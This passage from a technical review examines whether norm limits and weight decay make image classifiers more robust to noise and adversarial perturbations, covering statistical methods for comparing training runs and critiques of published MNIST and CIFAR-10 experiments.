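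Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, all without confidence intervals. Their conclusion that such improvements are unconvincing goes too far, because their own networks had ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less. But the survey does show that readers can't tell from these papers whether the improvements are larger than chance variation.

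The tuning search is random too. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five learning tasks, including CIFAR-10. Drawing new training and test data caused the most variance. New initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and changing the data order or repeating the tuning search each had about the same effect as new initial weights.

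The noise draw and the attack's random starts matter less. Averaging over ten shared noise draws reduces the variation from noise, and *RobustBench* reports very small fluctuations in AutoAttack results across four seeds.

### How many runs

The number of seeds depends on s, the standard deviation of the difference between paired networks, and δ, the smallest effect of interest. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

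n = 7.85 × (s/δ)² + 2

pairs. If s is 1.5 points, this gives 7 pairs for a gain of 2 points, 20 for 1 point and 73 for half a point.

A pilot of five pairs estimates s only roughly. A measured s of 1.5 is compatible with a true value between 0.9 and 4.3. Ten pairs are a sensible default for small networks.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest another standard, which is to call method A better than method B if A is likely to win at least 75% of individual comparisons. They calculate that testing this reliably requires 29 runs of each method. They also simulated what happens when researchers compare single runs and require a difference as large as a typical published improvement. In the simulations, researchers using this rule would have declared a winner in about 10% of cases where the methods were equally good, and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

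With five arms, two architectures, 20 tuning trials and ten final seeds, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each need 5 × 2 × (20 + 10) = 300 runs. CIFAR-10 needs 180 if it is limited to three arms. If a run takes 3 minutes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, all three datasets take about 90 hours, plus time for pilots and attacks.

Adversarial training of large networks is beyond this budget. Yan and colleagues needed about 52 hours for each run of their largest convolutional network, so running ten seeds in each of two arms would take about 43 days on one GPU. A team without that much GPU time should use a smaller network rather than reduce the number of seeds to one.

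### A paired comparison over five seeds

In this invented example, each row gives the accuracy of a plain and a bounded network on the same noisy test images. The two networks in a row also share a seed and a training split.

| Seed | Plain | Bounded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 83.5% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 78.1% | 79.3% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80.9% | 85.1% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 80.4% | 80.7% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 78.7% | 81.4% | 2.7 |
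| Mean | 80.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standard error of their mean is 1.5/√5 = 0.67. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives t = 2.0/0.67 = 2.98. For five pairs, the 5% threshold is 2.78, and the 95% confidence interval is

2.0 ± 2.78 × 0.67,

or roughly 0.1 to 3.9 points. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the methods were equally good, is 0.04.

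The result is evidence of some gain, but it does not establish a gain of at least 2 points, the smallest effect of interest, because most values in the lower half of the interval are below that.

Pairing helps when both networks tend to do well or badly with the same seed. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, gives the formula

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where X and Y are the two accuracies. In the example the covariance is positive. An unpaired test of the same ten numbers gives t = 1.60, which is not significant.

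Sharing initial weights may contribute little to this. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested the effect of changing a single random bit at the start of training. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed that this change can make networks disagree as much as a new seed does, depending on the training length. A norm limit changes far more than one bit. Pairing is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort, and because sharing the data split and the noisy test images removes other differences.

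The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which five numbers are too few to check. A sign-flip test assumes only that positive and negative differences would be equally likely if the methods were equally good. It tries all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs for the five differences and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here only the two combinations in which all five signs agree do so, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625.

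This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five pairs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, has the same minimum. *AgroVisNet* (2026) faced this limit when it compared a plant-disease classifier with six baselines over five seeds, and reported a paired t-test alongside the rank test. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.031.

With three pairs, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign-flip test can give is 0.25. Du used three seeds, found that gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points were never significant under this test, and presents this as useful caution. But a gain of 50 points would not have been significant either, so the result is not evidence against small gains.

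### Five seeds are not five confirmations

All five pairs in the example use the same dataset, code, tuned settings and test images. If the code adds noise after normalisation by mistake, or if the limit helps only because MNIST digits have black backgrounds, all five results will be affected. Repeating the comparison with new seeds shows how reliably a training recipe gives a result under one set of conditions, but not whether the result holds under others.

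The shared conditions also limit what extra seeds can achieve. Bouthillier and colleagues write the variance of an average over k runs as

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²,

where σ² is here the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs that comes from what they share. More runs shrink the first term but not the second. If ρ is 0.2, even an unlimited number of runs is worth no more than five independent ones.

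In their experiments, the limit was even lower. Any number of runs that changed only the initial weights was equivalent to at most about two complete repetitions with new data and new tuning. Changing everything except the tuning was equivalent to between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, and 100 such runs took 21 hours instead of 1,070. These figures are for the average accuracy of one method, whereas a paired comparison cancels part of the error that the two methods share. Still, using a new training and validation split for each pair improves the comparison and takes little extra compute.

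Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend drawing new test sets. For CIFAR-10, they pooled all 60,000 images and resampled them for every run. This measures more of the variation, but the results can no longer be compared with published scores on the standard test set, and no images are held back for a final test.

### McNemar's test for two fixed networks

Sometimes only two trained networks are available, perhaps because someone else published them. McNemar's test compares them on the same images and uses only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. If the bounded network alone is right on b images and the plain one alone on c, the test statistic is

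(b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

In the invented MNIST experiment from the first section, the bounded network got 40 more clean images right. If b is 90 and c is 50, the statistic is 1,600/140 = 11.4, with a p-value of about 0.0007. These two networks very probably differ in accuracy on images of this kind. But the test treats both networks as fixed, so it does not show that bounded training would give higher accuracy again with new seeds.

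The distinction matters most under noise. Suppose accuracy on noisy images has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, as in *Suppress and Diversify*, and two networks trained by the same method with different seeds are tested on 10,000 images. If exactly one of them is correct on 1,200 of the images, any difference above 68 images, or 0.68 points, is significant under McNemar's test. Two such networks will differ by more than that about 63% of the time.

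*Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026), a medical imaging paper, reports both kinds of test for one comparison. The test on individual images, combined over six seeds, gave a difference of 8.2 standard errors, but the 95% interval for the average difference across seeds ran from −0.005 to 0.032. Because that interval includes zero, the paper rightly concludes that the average effect is not clearly different from zero.

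McNemar's test also needs the prediction for every image. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) could not use it for one comparison on bird photographs because an earlier program had saved only overall scores.

### Several datasets

A simple test across datasets is the two-sided sign test, which counts how many favour the bounded networks. If the methods were equally good, five datasets would all favour the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so even five wins out of five are not significant at the 5% level. Six out of six would be, with a probability of 0.031. The test treats the datasets as independent, which is doubtful for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST because all three have pale shapes on black backgrounds.

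Rank tests also use the size of the differences, and Janez Demšar recommended them in 2006 for comparing classifiers over many datasets. They suit studies such as *Traditional machine learning vs. deep learning from dynamic graph representations* (2026), which compares methods on 72 protein datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers typically use three to five datasets, which is too few for these tests to detect much. For small collections, they prefer a rule by Dror and colleagues that accepts a method only if it improves results on every dataset after correcting for the number of tests.

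With three datasets, the team should analyse each one separately across its seeds and claim a general benefit only if all three show it. Pooling the ten seeds from each dataset into 30 results would wrongly treat seeds as independent confirmations of that benefit.

### Many values of σ and ε

A team that tests six noise strengths and six attack limits makes 12 comparisons. If the tests were independent and the methods equally good, the probability that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Results at neighbouring strengths are correlated, so the true probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

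The simplest remedy is to average accuracy over all the planned noise strengths and test the hypothesis on that average alone. The results should still show the full curve, with an interval at each point. The team can do the same for each attack norm.

If several primary outcomes remain, Holm's method controls the chance of any false positive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. For example, if the p-values for noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks are 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, the first passes because it is below 0.0167, but the second fails because it is above 0.025. The method stops there, so only the gain under noise counts as established.

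The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and all three would be significant under it. It suits exploring many corruptions, while Holm's method is better for the main claim.

### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes enough seeds and equal tuning. Each conclusion applies only to the datasets, architectures and disturbances in the experiment.

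| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy rises, and the drop under noise stays the same | The limit improves accuracy, but there is no evidence that it reduces sensitivity to noise |
| The drop under noise shrinks, and tuned dropout shrinks it as much | The benefit is real but not specific to norm limits |
| The drop under noise shrinks at equal clean accuracy, and other regularisers achieve less | The limit makes these networks more robust to this noise |
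| The limit helps, but training on noisy images helps much more | The limit works, but is a poor substitute when the noise is known in advance |
| Robust accuracy rises under simple PGD but not under AutoAttack or after logit rescaling | There is no evidence of greater robustness, and the attack probably failed |
| Robust accuracy rises under strong attacks over a range of ε | The limit improves robustness to the attacks tried, in that norm |
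| Certified accuracy rises | More test images have a guarantee at that ε and norm, even if accuracy under attack is unchanged |
| The gain appears only with batch normalisation and disappears after retuning the learning rate | The limit acted through the learning rate |
| The gain appears on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | The claim holds for MNIST only |
| The interval includes both zero and the smallest effect of interest | The experiment is inconclusive |
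| The whole interval lies below the smallest effect of interest | Any gain is too small to matter |

### A checklist for someone else's claim

- Does the claim state the type of disturbance, its norm and its size?
- Did the limit restrict the trained weights, and do the authors report the final norms of all layers?
- Did the plain network get as many tuning trials as the bounded one, including trials of the learning rate?
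- Do the networks differ only in the norm limit, or also in the optimiser, the training length or the architecture?
- Did the authors choose the limit and the stopping point without using the test set?
- How many training runs support each number, and is the gain large compared with the variation between seeds?
- Do the results include clean accuracy and at least one other remedy for overfitting?
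- For a claim about attacks, did the authors use AutoAttack or something stronger, and check the effect of logit scale?
- Does the gain appear on any dataset besides MNIST?
- Do the authors report every σ, ε and norm limit they tried?

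## What experiments with ordinary training found

Ordinary training uses unaltered images, with no added noise or adversarial examples. Researchers who added weight decay or a norm limit to it have reported results that seem to conflict. Weight decay made small digit classifiers much harder to attack, but strong weight decay made larger CIFAR-10 networks easier to attack. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022, and none meets all the conditions of the protocol above, so interpreting their results depends on the details of each design.

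### Weight decay on digits

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues reported 59% error under the one-step ℓ∞ attack for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier, compared with 99% in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their error on clean images was about 4%.

Weight decay contributed little to that figure, because the classifier's starting weights already did almost as well under attack. The researchers set each starting weight to the pixel's value in the average 3 minus its value in the average 7, then trained for 10,000 steps with a mild penalty on squared weights. Before training, the classifier had about 60% error under attack and 5.2% on clean images. Training with the penalty reduced error under attack by only about one point.

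The classifier with the 64% error given earlier is a better test, because it started from random weights and had a penalty 65 times as strong. Galloway and colleagues say that training from scratch with weight decay leads to roughly the same weights as subtracting one average digit from the other. Weight decay therefore does seem to move the boundary, close to where it would assign each image to the nearer average digit. The plain classifier that Galloway and colleagues trained also failed under the attack, so differences between their training and the earlier paper's are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

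A 2019 experiment by Galloway and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison, because they trained the same network with and without weight decay. Most of their study compares networks with and without batch normalisation on five datasets, which doesn't test weight norms. For the weight-decay test, they used a network with two hidden layers on MNIST digits enlarged from 28 pixels wide to 56 or 84, to see whether larger images are easier to attack. At the same ε, doubling the width gives the attacker four times as many pixels and doubles the ℓ2 size of the largest possible change.

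The results for digits 56 pixels wide were as follows.

| Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.2% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| No | Yes | 97.6% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| One layer | No | 98.2% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| One layer | Yes | 96.2% | 90.2% | 66.2% |

Without batch normalisation, weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 34.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. With batch normalisation, it raised accuracy under attack by 57.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. For digits 84 pixels wide, the gains were slightly larger (40.3 points without batch normalisation and 59.0 with it), but clean accuracy also fell further (by 1.3 and 5.0 points).

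The standard errors are all below one point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The researchers took the penalty strengths from a linear classifier and did not adjust them for this network, so these results are not the best of a long search.

The attack was weak by current standards, however. It started from the original image and took 100 steps of 0.001, so a pixel could reach the limit of 0.1 only if every step moved it in the same direction. The images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the limit was probably about 0.03 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A stronger attack would lower all four accuracies and might widen or narrow the gap, because an attack can miss weaknesses in a plain network with large logits or in a decayed network with very small ones.

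### A comparison that included adversarial training

Both of the small networks compared in the CIFAR-10 experiment in Galloway and colleagues' 2018 paper appear to have trained on adversarial examples, so the experiment is relevant to adversarial training but not to ordinary training. The paper describes 50 epochs of normal training followed by 200 epochs of adversarial training, and defines both networks by that procedure, one with weight decay and one without. It also attributes the rough texture of the plain network's first-layer filters to training on PGD examples. The 3 to 6 point advantage for weight decay at attacks below 16/255 therefore measures what weight decay adds to adversarial training.

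The two networks shared one random seed. Each had four layers, about 185,000 weights and no batch normalisation, and the decay coefficient was 0.001.

The researchers also tested the networks by swapping pixels at random, which needs no gradients. Weight decay helped whatever share of the pixels they swapped, especially when it was below 20%. With 26% of pixels swapped, the small network with weight decay scored 63.1%, while a much larger network scored 31.7% with adversarial training and 15.4% with ordinary training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, because the small network also had only 0.4% as many weights, a different architecture and softened training labels.

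### Early limits on layer norms

*Parseval Networks* (2017) was an early attempt to get robustness from constrained layers, and later researchers doubted its results. Liang and Huang read its main results as a slight improvement in most cases and a loss in some. Galloway and colleagues object that its attacks took only one step, so they may have missed adversarial examples. They also note that the paper applied weight decay only to the last layer, which makes the paper a poor test of weight decay.

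In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) limited the Lipschitz constant of each layer. Liang and Huang excluded both this method and Parseval training from their experiments because the methods may not control the true norm of a convolution. Both can work on the flattened kernel, whose norm understates how much the layer stretches an image.

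They also object that Gouk and colleagues' formulas for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms ignore padding and stride. The stride matters for the ℓ1 norm, which bounds the total change in the outputs relative to the total change in the inputs. Suppose a 3 × 3 kernel moves three pixels at a time. Each pixel then affects only one output, so changing one pixel by 1 changes the outputs by at most the largest weight. Ignoring the stride would mean adding up all nine weights, which could make the limit up to nine times stricter than intended.

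These objections concern how the methods work in convolutional layers. A method that limits the wrong norm may fail to improve robustness even if limiting the right one would succeed.

### Four architectures with sixteen settings each

Liang and Huang ran the broadest of these comparisons on CIFAR-10. They trained four architectures (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF), first without regularisation and then with four strengths each of weight decay, singular value clipping and two forms of norm decay, for 16 regularised settings in all. Norm decay is their own penalty, proportional to the average norm of the layers, and its two forms use the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms.

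All the networks had almost zero accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and at 4/255, so the researchers compared them at 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy at that limit.

| Network | Plain | Strongest weight decay | Tightest clipping | Strongest ℓ1 norm decay | Strongest ℓ∞ norm decay | Range of the 12 milder settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 52.2–62.5% |
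| ResNet | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 33.7–43.2% |
| SENet | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% | 31.0–38.2% |
| RegNet | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% | 27.7–34.3% |

At its strongest setting, every method lowered the robust accuracy of every network. The losses ranged from 1.8 to 17.0 points and averaged 7.8. Of the 48 milder settings, 22 raised robust accuracy and 26 lowered it.

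Liang and Huang report one figure for each setting and don't say how much it would vary between training runs. Their weakest weight decay gives a rough idea of that variation. With a coefficient of 0.00001 and batches of 128 images, decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 3% over the run, which should hardly affect robustness. Yet robust accuracy was 3.9 points higher than the plain network's for the ResNet and 3.8 points lower for the RegNet. Differences of up to about four points may therefore be due to chance.

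By that standard, 11 of the 16 losses at the strongest settings are too large to dismiss. Only two of the 22 gains are that large, and both came from clipping the ResNet's singular values, at 1 and at 1.5. The larger gain is the best of the ResNet's 16 results on the test images, so it probably overstates the benefit. All 16 RegNet settings scored below the plain network, but they were all compared with a single plain run. If that run scored unusually high by chance, every setting would look harmful.

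According to the paper's summary, these methods can improve generalisation but can slightly hurt robustness. The table supports the first claim, since 43 of the 64 regularised networks had higher clean accuracy than their plain counterparts. It also supports the second claim for strong regularisation, though the loss of robustness is often more than slight. For weaker regularisation, the table shows no reliable change in robustness.

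Liang and Huang also see a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, with higher clean accuracy usually accompanied by lower robust accuracy. Weight decay fits this pattern at its strongest setting, which raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points in all four architectures. Singular value clipping doesn't fit it, because clean accuracy and robustness moved in the same direction. On the ResNet, a limit of 1.5 improved robustness and raised clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.2%, while on the VGG network all four limits lowered both.

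The results are also limited evidence about smoothness. The ResNet, SENet and RegNet architectures normally use batch normalisation after their convolutions, which largely cancels the direct effect of smaller weights. The experiment therefore shows that common ways of reducing weight norms did not make these networks robust, but not whether a smaller Lipschitz constant for the whole function would.

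Liang and Huang suggest that a constrained network may have to give up local smoothness near the images to keep its clean accuracy. A change in the effective learning rate could also explain the losses. All the networks started from a learning rate of 0.01, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Accuracy under noise

The 2022 paper *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* compared five training schemes under Gaussian noise on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. Only two penalise weight norms. One uses ordinary weight decay, and the other penalises the squared spectral norm of each layer. Two others penalise the network's Jacobian, the matrix of local slopes relating its outputs to its inputs, and the fifth uses no penalty.

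The researchers used each scheme to train small convolutional networks for 50 epochs. They tried two learning rates, two batch sizes and four penalty strengths, and trained five networks at each setting. They kept the setting with the lowest average loss on clean validation images.

| Scheme | KMNIST, clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.36% | 90.35% |
| Weight decay | 95.58% | 90.64% |
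| Spectral norm penalty on each layer | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Spectral norm penalty on the Jacobian | 96.61% | 91.10% |

On KMNIST, the two weight penalties raised clean accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points, several times the standard deviation between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains were about 0.3 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The drop from clean to noisy accuracy differed little between the schemes. If the drops were equal, the penalised KMNIST networks would also have scored one or two points higher on noisy images, but only because their clean accuracy was higher.

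The tuning procedure could have hidden a benefit of the penalties. The researchers chose the penalty strength that worked best on clean images, so they might have rejected one strong enough to reduce sensitivity to noise. Tuning also slightly favoured the penalties, because each network with a penalty had 16 combinations of settings to choose from, while the plain network had only four because it had no penalty strength to vary.

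The MNIST experiment by Galloway and colleagues suggests that the first problem matters more. Their noise had a standard deviation of 1 on rescaled images, or about 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. On digits 56 pixels wide, weight decay reduced the drop in accuracy from 4.4 to 1.7 points without batch normalisation and from 18.9 to 6.0 points with it. Their penalty was strong enough to lower clean accuracy, so choosing the penalty that gave the best clean accuracy would have ruled it out.

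A strong penalty can thus make digit classifiers less sensitive to noise, while a penalty chosen for clean accuracy may only raise accuracy about equally at every noise level. Neither experiment tested weight penalties on noisy photographs. The gain on MNIST could also depend on the images' black backgrounds, which make noise easy to filter out.

The 2022 paper also tested three kinds of attack, including Square Attack. No scheme was best in every test. Every penalty except weight decay came first in at least one, including the spectral penalty on each layer. The ranking changed with the dataset and the attack, so these results are weak evidence that the choice of weight norm matters.

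### Two networks with equal clean accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues matched the clean accuracy of their two CIFAR-10 networks at about 45%, avoiding one of the main problems in this literature. The network with the tighter Lipschitz bound lost accuracy more slowly under ℓ2 attack.

The paper states the two bounds, 15.2 and 7,618.8, in the rescaled norm described earlier. Ordinary Euclidean distance is easier to interpret, and with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, converting to it means multiplying each bound by √(10/3,072) = 0.057. This gives about 0.87 for the constrained network and 435 for the other. By the margin formula above, a margin of 1 would guarantee a radius of 0.82 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second, in the units of the network's input.

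That comparison makes the constrained network look better than it should, because its margins are probably smaller. Its average probability for the correct class started lower than the other network's and fell more slowly under attack. Certified accuracy, which takes the margins into account, would have tested the benefit more directly.

The networks differed in much more than the constraint.

| | Constrained network | Comparison network |
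|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Muon | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.23 | 0.0081 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| Limit on each matrix | 3, by the spectral soft cap | None |
| Lipschitz bound | 15.2 | 7,618.8 |

Both were small, fully connected networks without biases, trained for 20 epochs with no data augmentation and a single seed. The 1,600-network comparison described earlier suggests that Muon may produce smoother networks even without a cap. Newhouse and colleagues could have removed this difference by training the comparison network with Muon too.

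The constrained network's lower probabilities suggest that its logits were smaller, which may have changed how well the gradient attack worked on it. Repeating the attack at several logit scales would show whether the gap between the two networks depends on this. Clean accuracy was also only 45%, while most of Liang and Huang's networks exceeded 90%. The experiment is evidence that a strict limit can help a weak classifier, but it doesn't show whether a good classifier could meet the same limit.

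### Weight decay at the usual attack limit

Weight decay alone gave no robustness in a recent test. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied why adversarially trained networks respond strongly to only a few pixels. To check that weight decay was not the cause, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with several decay strengths, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

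Using PGD instead of the stronger AutoAttack does not undermine this result, because a stronger attack could only lower the accuracy further. The size of the perturbation matters more. Liang and Huang had already found that regularised networks fail almost completely at 8/255, so a test at that size cannot reveal a small improvement.

Suppose the image farthest from the decision boundary in a plain network is 3/255 away, and weight decay multiplies every image's distance from the boundary by 1.5. The farthest image is now 4.5/255 away. Every image has become harder to attack, but robust accuracy at 8/255 is still zero.

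Lunk and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to tell frogs from ships, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training, and a related penalty on how much the output can change near each image, made these networks more robust than ordinary training with or without weight decay did. The decay coefficient was only about 0.0003, so this test does not rule out a benefit from much stronger decay.

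### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less when you take their conditions into account. The table shows how adding weight decay to ordinary training changed accuracy, in percentage points. Attack limits are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | ℓ∞ limit | Batch normalisation | Change in clean accuracy | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues, linear classifier, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | No | −2.4 | +35 |
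| Galloway and colleagues, two hidden layers, MNIST at 56 pixels | About 0.03 | No | −0.6 | +34.7 |
| Galloway and colleagues, the same with batch normalisation | About 0.03 | One layer | −2.0 | +57.6 |
| Liang and Huang, strongest decay, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | Usual in three of the four | +1.1 to +1.8 | −3.9 to −12.2 |
| Lunk and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Usual | Not comparable | None |

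The size of the attack partly explains why a norm limit can help in one test and appear useless in another, but the task also matters. The linear classifier gained 35 points even under the largest attack in the table. Its task, telling a 3 from a 7, is easy, and the classes are far enough apart that the boundary can move far from the images. CIFAR-10 classes are much closer together in ℓ∞ distance, and the networks that separate them well start with boundaries very close to the images.

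In the digit experiments, weight decay lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness. In Liang and Huang's CIFAR-10 experiment, strong weight decay raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This suggests that the penalty acted differently in the two settings. On digits, it probably kept the logits small, so that images already classified correctly continued to influence the boundary. On CIFAR-10, it probably acted largely through the effective learning rate, which can improve clean accuracy without moving the boundary away from the images.

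Batch normalisation is probably the reason for this difference. In a ResNet, it usually follows every convolution, so weight decay has little direct control over the function outside the last layer. Weight decay helped the digit network with batch normalisation even more than the one without it, which complicates this explanation. But that network normalised only one hidden layer, and weight decay could still limit the others.

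The architecture can affect robustness more than the norm penalty does. Galloway and colleagues removed batch normalisation from an eight-layer VGG network and raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD, with perturbations limited to the equivalent of about 2/255, from 35.7% to 52.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.9%. The 17-point gain is almost three times the best that Liang and Huang found from any norm method. Liang and Huang's plain VGG network was also at least 23 points more robust than their other three plain networks. A comparison that changes both the architecture and the norm limit can therefore easily attribute to the limit a gain that came from the architecture.

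The constraints also differ in strictness. Newhouse and colleagues limited every matrix in a network without normalisation, which capped how fast its output could change as the input changed, whereas weight decay in a ResNet sets no such cap. The higher robustness of their network therefore does not contradict the failure of weight decay at 8/255, even before accounting for the different optimisers and the much lower clean accuracy.

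These explanations remain partly untested because no experiment here tested them separately. The most useful next test would be to train Liang and Huang's CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, retuning the learning rate for each norm limit and repeating every run over several seeds. If a smaller Lipschitz constant helps, tighter limits should improve robustness at 1/255 or 2/255 in the networks without normalisation. If tighter limits still reduce robustness in those networks, batch normalisation is not the cause.

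## What experiments with adversarial training or Lipschitz networks found

Ordinary training doesn't directly optimise for resistance to attack, so any robustness a norm limit produces is a side effect. Adversarial training and Lipschitz networks aim at robustness directly. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, while a Lipschitz network limits every layer strictly enough that its margins guarantee resistance to attacks up to a known size. In adversarial training, a norm limit can help mainly by reducing overfitting, which is much more severe than in ordinary training.

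### Robust overfitting

Xiao and colleagues trained a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 images attacked within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It misclassified 0.02% of the attacked training images and 58.9% of the attacked test images. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a gap of 10.5 points between training and test error on clean images.

Late in training, accuracy on attacked training images usually keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. This is called robust overfitting. One remedy is early stopping, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, credit to Rice and colleagues (2020).

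Ghiasi and colleagues examined how weight decay affects the late decline in robust accuracy. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at many decay strengths and tracked its accuracy on attacked validation images (its robust accuracy). Robust accuracy fell towards the end of training when decay was weak. Strong decay prevented the fall, but the network could no longer fit the attacked training images, so its robust accuracy was lower overall. Even at the best decay strength, 0.00089, the loss on attacked validation images rose late in training.

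Xiao and colleagues found the same conflict when they varied the decay coefficient from 0.001 to 0.009. The robust generalisation gap was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007. But from 0.006 upwards the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images, and at 0.009 it learned nothing. Robust accuracy was highest at 0.0005, well below the range with the smallest gaps. Choosing the norm limit that minimises the gap would therefore make the limit too tight.

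### Spectral limits in adversarial training

In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) ran the broadest test of a hard limit on layer norms. They capped the spectral norm of every layer at a value β and compared capped and uncapped networks in 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. Ten combinations used ordinary training. The other 32 used adversarial training with one of three attacks: a one-step gradient attack, PGD with 15 steps, or an attack that penalises large perturbations instead of forbidding them.

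The cap raised accuracy under attack in 27 of the 32 adversarial combinations and left it unchanged in the other five. The average gain was 8 points over 20 combinations on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points over nine combinations on MNIST. The MNIST gain was smaller partly because most of the uncapped networks already scored above 90%.

Farnia and colleagues also report accuracy on attacked training images, so the gains can be split into the two parts described earlier. All figures below are percentages or percentage points, measured under the attack used in training.

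| Network and training attack | Training accuracy, plain → capped | Test accuracy, plain → capped | Gain on training images | Gain from smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 PGD | 99 → 92 | 50 → 62 | −7 | +19 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ PGD | 99 → 86 | 44 → 54 | −13 | +23 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ PGD | 98 → 72 | 44 → 53 | −26 | +35 |
| Two hidden layers, CIFAR-10, one-step ℓ2 | 57 → 66 | 36 → 49 | +9 | +4 |
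| One hidden layer, MNIST, one-step ℓ2 | 88 → 100 | 88 → 96 | +12 | −4 |

The same cap can evidently help for different reasons in different networks. It made the three larger networks worse on attacked training images, so the whole benefit came from a smaller gap between training and test performance. In the two small fully connected networks, most or all of the benefit appeared on the training images, so the cap made the training problem easier to solve.

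Other regularisers produced some of the same benefit, as expected if reduced overfitting explains the gains in large networks. On AlexNet with ℓ2 PGD training, validation accuracy under attack was 48% with no regulariser, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the spectral cap. The cap did best, but Farnia and colleagues tried four to six values of β and report only one strength each for dropout and weight decay. Their validation set had 500 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 5-point lead over weight decay is suggestive at best.

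A further comparison shows that measuring the norm correctly matters. Capping the norm of the flattened kernel at 1.6 left the two convolutional layers with true norms of 7.7 and 7.5, and the network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images and 55% on attacked validation images. Capping the true norm at 1.6 instead gave 92% and 60%.

The cap also made AlexNet more robust without adversarial training, but adversarial training alone helped more, and using both helped most. Adding the cap to PGD training of AlexNet increased training time by only about 5%.

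These results have two weaknesses. Farnia and colleagues tested each network against the kind of attack it had trained on, and did not use AutoAttack or check for logit scale. The plain networks also had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, so they overfitted badly. A plain network with tuned weight decay and early stopping would have been a stronger baseline.

Their ℓ2 limit of 2.44 for CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the usual 0.5, because their pixels must have been on a different scale. They set the limit at 5% of the average image's ℓ2 norm, which implies an average norm of about 49. An image of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 would have to be almost white to have a norm that large.

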